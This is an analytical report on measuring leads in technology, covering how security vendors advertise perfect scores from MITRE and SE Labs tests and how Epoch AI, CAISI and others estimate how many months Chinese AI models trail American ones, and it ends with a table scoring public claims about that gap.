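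There is still a decent case for tests that vendors pay for. Good testing is expensive, and John Shaw of Sophos told SecurityWeek that it is "close to impossible" for a single customer to run a statistically significant test that simulates the real world. Vendors also know how to set up their own products, and an outsider who gets this wrong will understate what the products can do. Vikram Phatak, the head of NSS Labs, defended Cylance over the 48 samples, saying that its execution had been problematic but not its approach. Cylance's complaint about stale samples also had some merit, although an independent tester told SecurityWeek that most laboratories gather their own samples. The retrospective test that Cylance paid for tested its main claim better than a comparison on last month's malware would have.

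### How vendors get to 100%

The best-known independent tests come from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research programmes for the US government. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods attackers use, and has run evaluations based on it since 2018. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how MITRE's staff choose a real group of hackers, work out from public reports how it operates, and recreate its attack on a simulated network. Vendors enter their products voluntarily.

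In the detection part of the test, the attack runs from start to finish without interference, and MITRE records what each product showed at each sub-step. The results range from nothing, to a bare record of the event, to an alert that it is malicious, to an alert that also explains what the attacker was doing and how. A separate protection test records whether the product blocked the attack and how far the attacker had got by then. MITRE gives no overall score or ranking, so vendors work out their own.

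*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined CrowdStrike's advertised claim of 100% detection across all 20 steps of a simulated attack. Those steps contained 174 sub-steps, and the published results support three very different detection figures.

| What counts as a detection | CrowdStrike's result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a step, by CrowdStrike's count | 20 of 20 | 100% |
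| Recording a sub-step | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Raising an alarm about a sub-step | 64 of 174 | 37% |

All of these figures are true. CrowdStrike could argue that the first is the most useful, because a defender who notices an intruder at every stage doesn't need an alarm for every action, and too many alarms would bury the important ones. But Shen and colleagues found that missing certain sub-steps makes it hard to connect the later parts of an attack to the earlier parts, and a count of 20 out of 20 doesn't show whether a product missed any of these. They also found similar claims from other vendors.

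Vendors can also improve their results by changing the product's settings during the test. In the 2024 round, they could use an optional fourth day to repeat steps and try for a better result, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*. For the 2025 round, Sophos advertises 100% detection of 90 sub-steps with "zero misses", and explains in a footnote that this comes from the "Configuration Change" run. Customers usually can't adjust the settings and start again during a real attack.

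Several other vendors advertised 100% scores in some category that year. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes a warning that Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave after the previous round. She said that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only the favourable parts of its results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a competition instead of a chance to improve.

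Perfect scores are common in other tests too. In a September 2025 test of seven products, SE Labs (2025) gave five of them 100%, and the lowest total was 97%. CrowdStrike (2025), which made one of the five, announced that its product had "once again proven its leadership". Its score is no evidence of a lead over the four competitors that matched it. It is also weak evidence of a lead over attackers, because a test on which most products score 100% is probably easier than a determined attack.

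### Why vendors left MITRE's test

The number of vendors in MITRE's main evaluation fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, and then 11 in 2025, according to Techzine (2025). Three of the largest, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to put their resources into product development.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that the evaluation takes a lot of work. He told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE tries to make it harder each year and may have gone too far (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). MITRE had also let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, pointed out that MITRE had recently begun recording how many alerts each product raised, and that the 2025 test would include cloud systems for the first time. Igal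 Gofman, a director at CrowdStrike, thought the evaluations had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of security.

These explanations are compatible, and there is no public evidence that any of the three expected to do badly. But vendors with excellent results have little to gain from a harder test. In its withdrawal statement, Palo Alto Networks repeated that it had achieved 100% technique-level detection in the previous two evaluations, with no delays or configuration changes. It could not improve on that score, but it could keep advertising it after withdrawing. Microsoft was also advertising its results as recently as December 2024.

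Because vendors choose whether to enter, the published results are a poor guide to the whole industry. If the vendors that expect to do worst stay away, the average rises even though no product has improved. Clancy also warned against comparing one year with another, because each round imitates different attackers. A rising average therefore doesn't show that defenders are gaining on attackers.

MITRE has promised changes. It set up an advisory council in February 2026 and advertised the 2026 evaluation as having a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" (MITRE's *RSAC 2026* (2026)). Meanwhile, some vendors have moved to a new SE Labs programme called PIVOT, in which trained hackers imitate criminal and state-backed groups through a whole attack. Participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos (Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection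 Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026)). SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from the research firms Forrester and Gartner have examined the evidence.

Outside review should make it harder for vendors to pick out flattering numbers. PIVOT also records whether a product stopped an attack or only detected it while the attacker carried on, which is what a customer most needs to know. But it uses the methods of known groups, as MITRE's evaluations do. It will be a better measure of a vendor's lead over attackers if its hackers are free to change their approach when a product blocks them.

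### When a regulator checks the number

Regulators occasionally compare an advertised accuracy with a tested one. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text, according to a 2025 notice by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In its complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, where tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time.

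The FTC said Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing. The 98% figure might therefore have been about right for student essays, though the public excerpts of the case don't establish this. CyberScoop reported that Workado settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing and had to write to its customers about the settlement. The final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any accuracy it advertises.

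The FTC also took action against Evolv, which makes AI-based weapon scanners for places such as schools, over its claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. In both cases the regulator could ask for evidence about the existing product. A claim to be 25 months ahead of attackers is harder to regulate, because it also depends on what attackers will do once they have a copy of the product.

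## Measuring the gap between AI models

AI developers choose which test scores to advertise, just as security vendors do. But several outside groups also test AI models or collect other people's results, and they convert the scores into a gap in months, as in "Chinese models are seven months behind". These figures are the closest measure of who is ahead in AI, but estimates for one Chinese model in July 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to six months, mostly because people used different tests and calculations.

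### From test scores to months

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score based on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Converting benchmark results into a gap in months takes four steps.

1. Choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI scores only models that have enough public results.
2. Merge the results into one scale. A plain average would not work, because models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI instead assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how steeply scores on it rise with ability. A statistical program then finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The scale has two fixed points, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5.
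3. Find the date when the leader first passed the follower's score.
4. Count the months from that date to the follower's release.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had set the American record at 156.2 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro had raised it to 158.6 on 5 March. American models therefore passed Kimi K3's level 4.4 months before its release. The gap is 5.3 months if counted from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record-holder that Kimi K3 beats. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) reports both figures as a range in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

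CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar method but runs the tests itself and works with individual questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. To estimate how far a Chinese model lags, CAISI looks for an American model of about the same ability and counts back to its release.

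Stanford University's annual AI Index compared American and Chinese models using Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Stanford's finding that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and that the gap had "effectively closed".

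The 2.7% gap is hard to interpret because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero. If the leading models have ratings of about 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and under the usual chess formula voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave those odds unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. The percentage also can't be converted into months. Voters apparently found it hard to tell the two models apart on the questions they chose to ask, but many of those questions may have been easy for both.

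### What the measurements found

CAISI repeated its exercise in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, tracks the gap as a percentage of performance. The table lists these results with the earlier ones.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
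|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 3 months on average, 7 points |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford, quoted by China Daily | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months on average, 8 points |
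| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by China Daily | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% |

The rise in the open-weight lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind. The first estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two estimates cover different periods. The table also doesn't show that Chinese models were several months behind other open-weight models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Epoch AI used a looser standard for catching up when it compared open and closed models. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B had also briefly matched the best closed model in 2024.

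The measures can even move in opposite directions. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. On Epoch AI's scores, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew slightly over the same period, from 8.2 points to 8.9, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That increase is well within the margin of error, but Epoch's scores show no sign of a record narrowing in June. Epoch's gap then fell sharply in July, to 5.2 points, when Kimi K3 came out.

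By late November, Ahmed (2026) was forecasting a wider gap. According to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, with their developers under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### How long each American lead lasted

An average lag can hide how long individual leads lasted. The next table lists every American model that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and August 2026, and shows how long it took for a Chinese model to score at least as high. The scores are from Epoch AI as of 1 September 2026.

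| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
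| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | None by 1 September | | At least 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | None by 1 September | | At least 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | None by 1 September | | At least 2.8 |

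The median of the ten completed leads is about six and a half months. Only six Chinese releases ended all ten, so the leads are not independent observations. Each lead is also uncertain by a couple of months. Kimi K3's score, for instance, has a 90% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way.

The leads seem to have been getting shorter since o3, but this is partly an illusion. As with the NSA's leads in cryptography, any recent lead that has already ended must have been short. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead, which began in March and was still running, had already outlasted GPT-5.3 Codex's.

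### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. According to its later analysis, the frontier has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points, rather than four (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

Most of the difference comes from what counts as matching a score. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. This rule is generous because the closed model may still be ahead in the other 95%. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

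The rest arises because progress comes in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been the first closed model to pass 151.6, on 18 November 2025. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

| Date | Gap in points | Gap divided by 14 points a year | Time since the frontier passed 151.6 |
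|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2026 | 6.1 | 5.3 months | 5.0 months |
| 23 April 2026 | 7.8 | 6.6 months | 5.1 months |

In three days, the lag grew by more than a month when calculated by division, but by three days when calculated by matching dates. Matching dates with the strict rule is the better default for describing the past, because it relies on when companies released their models and doesn't assume a steady pace. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is closer to a lower limit.

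Neither calculation gives the length of the leader's current lead, which is what people usually want to know. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). On the ECI, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3 at 4.4 to 5.3 months. But by extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026. That lead would be longer than any completed lead in the table above.

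The forecast used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, and Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 suggests that the wait could be shorter. Epoch AI also revised its score for the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, from 159.4 in May to 161.7 in September, though the model was the same. At 14 points a year, that revision equals about two months of progress.

### Kimi K3: two weeks or six months

The choice of benchmarks can affect the measured gap even more than the arithmetic does. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Kimi K3 had cut the American lead from between six and eight months to a couple of weeks. It drew on "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

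An index by the testing company Artificial Analysis gave some support for this. It ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 (only 37 days older) and GPT-5.6 Sol (only seven days older). Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older. On this index, scaling01 puts the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months, using the same date-matching method that gives 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. scaling01 thinks Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks also favors such tasks and contains no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hard mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability, which seems right. A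 company choosing a coding assistant should therefore give it more weight than the ECI, but the ECI matters more to a government worried about the worst a rival's best model could do.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind overall, with six as a median guess.

### CAISI's eight months and the objections to it

By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of results may be accurate, since they come largely from different tests.

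On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by no more than seven percentage points. The large differences were on the other three:

- 79% to 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.
- 78% to 44% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language.
- 71% to 32% on a set of hacking challenges.

CAISI developed two of these three benchmarks itself, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI also gives five subject areas equal weight, so the one hacking benchmark counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's score on the hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

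CAISI committed to the whole suite of tests in advance, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests to suit the result. Private tests are also valuable because a developer can't train its model on questions it hasn't seen. The benchmarks with small gaps are weak evidence that the models are equal, because DeepSeek V4 scored at least 90% on four of the six and a better model could not score much higher. However, an evaluator could still commit in advance to kinds of test on which American models were already known to be strong.

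CAISI ran every model with the same general-purpose agent software and processing budgets to make the comparison fair. Another objection is that this setup may suit some models better than others. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on one science benchmark, so it is unlikely to have made a simple mistake in setting up the model.

The best support for CAISI's estimate comes from Epoch AI, which gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5 150. But Epoch also scored two slightly earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, a little above DeepSeek V4. By strict date-matching, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind. CAISI's figure of eight months therefore looks about right for DeepSeek V4 but probably too long for China's best model that spring, although the margins of error overlap. CAISI, however, presented eight months as the usual American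 lead over China.

The drop in the gap to six months in July may not mean that China was catching up, because CAISI had changed the tests. They no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

Government evaluators have interests too. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, calls it a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". DeepSeek and China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, have the opposite interest. An interest doesn't make a measurement wrong, and CAISI's July report said that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. But these interests are a reason to prefer results that somebody with different interests can reproduce, and no outsider can reproduce the PortBench results.

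### What makes the gap look too small or too large

Part of the leader's progress is not visible until it releases its models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public could not use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The delay did not affect the date-matched lag of Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 was well below both models. When a Chinese model reaches that level, the lead will be about three and a half months longer if counted from February than if counted from June. Chinese companies may also hold models back, and counting those models would shorten the lead.

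Training a model for particular benchmarks makes it look closer to the leading models than it is. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimize more for public ones. It thinks its own figure may understate the gap for this reason and because some models are unreleased.

Distillation is harder to account for. A rival that trains on a leading model's outputs gains some real ability, which narrows the lead, but its model may be better at benchmark-style questions than at unfamiliar work. thezvi describes Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled" and thinks it likely does better on benchmarks than in practice. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed. If it has contributed a lot, the lag measured while distillation was easy will be a poor guide to the lag after a crackdown.

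Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance, usually makes the model look worse than it is. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt its developer recommends, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. Evaluators who know American models better could therefore easily overstate how far Chinese models lag. The bias can also favour the model that is behind. thezvi points out that Kimi K3's published scores all come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

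CAISI also tested the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do, which is sensible for comparing the two countries' technology. But ordinary users can't switch those safeguards off, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. For someone with harmful aims, the gap between the closed and open models they can use may be smaller than CAISI's figure.

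Finally, two models with the same overall score may not be able to do the same work, because an average can conceal a large weakness. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed Kimi K3's hacking skills significantly below those of the newest leading models. The ECI also doesn't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run, or how fast. scaling01 argues that this would matter a great deal in a serious contest between the United States and China. If both had equally good models but one had ten times the computing power to run them, it could do about ten times as much work even though the ECI gap would be zero.

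## What AI developers and officials said about their lead, and what followed

AI developers made claims about their lead years before anyone measured it in months. Some claims describe the present gap, such as "they are six months behind us", and can be compared with measurements for the same date. Others predict when a rival will match a particular model, and can be checked once that happens. Speakers often don't make clear which kind they mean.

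### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse on a large scale, and published a version about 8% of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the work. But OpenAI expected withholding the model to limit how many did so at first, and to give the AI community "more time" to discuss the consequences.

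OpenAI was claiming a defenders' window but didn't say how long it would last. The announcement mentioned only one period, six months, after which the company promised to discuss its strategy again. In May it released a version about a quarter of the full size, partly because it believed many groups could already train a similar one. The next month Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told a congressional committee that controlling the spread of AI capabilities was "difficult-by-default" (Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

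Other groups caught up within the six months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had publicly released a full-size copy, in some cases by choice. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had revealed a similar model called Grover in May but withheld the large versions.

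Two master's students at Brown University then ended the lead. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and, like OpenAI, collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets. They released it in late August, arguing that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text and that many other people could have built one.

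OpenAI's lead therefore lasted about six months if measured to the first public copy, and less if measured to the first private one. For part of that time, it depended on other groups choosing not to publish copies they could have published, until one team disagreed and published its own.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, by which time other groups had released larger models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been very useful because the work was so easy to replicate. That is a fair criticism as far as OpenAI's lead is concerned, but OpenAI and its research partners did learn something during the staged release. In one experiment, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI also found that automatic detectors were about 90%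 to 95% accurate, but thought a practical system might need at least 99.9%.

It was harder to predict when people would misuse such models than when they would copy them. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark as later saying that someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. By then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, though that price appears to be for the smallest version.

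### Two confident claims before DeepSeek's R1

In June 2023, at an event in India, an investor asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether a small team with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training foundation models, but that it was the team's job to try anyway. He didn't specify a period, and the adversary was a hypothetical start-up, so there is no ratio to calculate for this claim.

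In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that the United States was probably "two or three years" ahead of China in AI, which he called an eternity in his world. By December he said that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months.

### What R1 matched

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model that, like OpenAI's o1, works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1. The next week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

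On Epoch AI's scores, R1 matched o1-mini, which OpenAI had released 4.3 months earlier. It did not match the full version of o1, which had come out only about a month before R1. O1-mini had set a record, so R1 was also better than every American model available when Schmidt spoke in May 2024. If Schmidt meant that China would need two or three years to match those models, the ratio is at most 0.4, because China took less than nine months.

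R1 is weaker evidence against Altman. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, but many people took it as proof that a small team could compete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited reports that DeepSeek had some 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, or about 100 times the budget of the team the investor had asked Altman about.

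### Why Amodei thought the gap remained

Later that month, Amodei argued in an essay that R1 had not closed the gap and that the United States should tighten its export controls on chips. He thought that V3, released in December, was the more important model and that it came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older.

Amodei also thought that DeepSeek had done well, but that its model's low cost was roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model after seven months should cost a little under half as much as the original, and after ten months about a third. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the American models in the comparison, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, not the billions that some commentators supposed.

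R1 needed a different explanation because it was much closer to the frontier than V3. Its developers had added a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Amodei pointed out that companies had so far spent little on this stage, so a small amount of spending still produced a large improvement and several companies could reach the same level for a while. He expected the leaders to move ahead again as spending grew.

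Events in 2025 mostly supported that forecast. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 appeared. It released o3 in April, and no Chinese model matched it on the ECI for 9.4 months, the longest completed lead since September 2024. Amodei didn't say how wide the gap would become, so his forecast has no ratio either.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, gave another reason to doubt that China had caught up. He expected the gap to be bigger without distillation, according to *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Some users had reported that a DeepSeek model introduced itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because any model trained on the web may pick up the large amount of ChatGPT-written text there. Even if Heim is right, DeepSeek still had the capability.

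Many commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment". Recorded Future, a security company, instead compared the reaction to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. But anyone could download and test R1, while almost nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles before spy satellites. In May 2025 Recorded Future estimated, mainly from public ratings, that Chinese models were about three to six months behind American ones, and it thought the gap was shrinking.

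### January 2026

Claims about the size of the US lead over China in AI could differ widely within a few days. On 13 January 2026 President Trump said that the United States was leading "by a tremendous amount", and on 16 and 21 January he said "by a lot". On 20 January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Chinese models were six months behind. Tuquero (2026) collected these remarks for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*.

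David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China was three to six months behind the United States. In September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said it was "nanoseconds" behind. On 21 January 2026 Sacks said only that the United States was still in the lead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told PolitiFact that a Chinese company would match each new leading American model in roughly six to 18 months.

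PolitiFact rated Trump's claim Half True because industry leaders and experts put the lead at only a few months. That rating is reasonable for a statement that doesn't specify a capability. If "AI" means the ability of the best models, six months is hardly a lot. But PolitiFact also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who sees a "really big difference" in the quality and quantity of chips the two countries can make. On chips, Trump was right. Still, no later event could prove "by a lot" false, and the same is true of Louis Johnson's 1949 remark about the American lead in atomic weapons.

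### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) says that the best American models are estimated to be "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. It describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and disrupts distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China has nothing comparable to that year's biggest advances until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States doesn't act and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

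Anthropic bases its argument on computing power. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that clever methods can't make up for this, because researchers need computing power to discover them. It believes Chinese companies have stayed close only by getting round export controls and copying American models. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave the argument some support in 2024 when he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

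A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about two to four times the median of the ten completed leads on the ECI since September 2024, and longer than any of them. Chip controls had been in force since 2022, but Epoch AI found that lags from 2023 to 2025 averaged only seven months, though they ran as high as 14. Anthropic may be right that the loopholes have kept the usual lead short, but this explanation also makes its forecast hard to test. If the lead in 2028 is short, Anthropic can say that the government did too little. The forecast would be clearly wrong only if the government adopted the measures, they worked as intended, and China still kept up.

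The dates also allow a much wider range of leads than 12 to 24 months. A model released in January 2028 and matched in December 2030 would have led for 35 months, and one released in December 2028 and matched the next month would have led for one, but both would fit "2029 or 2030". The figure of 12 to 24 months is therefore the part worth scoring, which nobody can do before 2029.

### Fourteen claims and their ratios

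Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead at three to six months in April 2026, and Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, put it at six months that September.

The table gives two figures for each claim where possible. The "gap then" is how long before the claim an American model had first passed the best Chinese score available on the date of the claim. The "time to match" is how long after the claim a Chinese model equalled the best American model of that date. Both are in rounded months and use Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Schmidt's gap instead uses the range of lags Epoch AI found for the period since 2023. The adversary is China except in the first two rows. The calculation leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

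| Date | Speaker | Claim | Gap then | Gap ÷ claim | Time to match | Time ÷ claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI | "More time" before others copy GPT-2 | Not measured | None | About 6 | None |
| Jun 2023 | Altman | "Totally hopeless" for a small team | Not measured | None | No clear event | None |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | "Two or three years" | 4 to 14 | At most 0.6 | At most 9 | At most 0.4 |
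| Jan 2025 | Amodei | V3 is close to models 7 to 10 months older | 1 (for R1) | None | 6 | None |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 months | 5 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 9 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Jun 2025 | Sacks | 3 to 6 months | 6 | 1 to 2 | 7 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Sep 2025 | Huang | "Nanoseconds" | 5 | None | 6 | None |
| Jan 2026 | Trump | "By a lot" | 9 | None | 6 | None |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | 6 months | 9 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 |
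| Jan 2026 | Sheehan | 6 to 18 months after each release | Not claimed | None | 7 (GPT-5.2 Pro, from its release) | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Apr 2026 | Bessent | 3 to 6 months | 5 | 0.8 to 1.7 | At least 4 | At least 0.7 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "At least several months" | 6 | None | At least 3 | None |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 12 to 24 months in 2028, if policy tightens | Not claimed | None | Not before 2029 | None yet |
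| Sep 2026 | Lee | 6 months | 6 | 1 | Still running | None yet |

The lead Schmidt claimed was much too long on either measure. The later estimates of the present gap were about right or slightly too short. Using the midpoint of each range, the median ratio for the five claims from Recorded Future to Lee is 1.1. The evidence doesn't support anything more precise, because the margin of error on a single ECI score equals about two months of progress.

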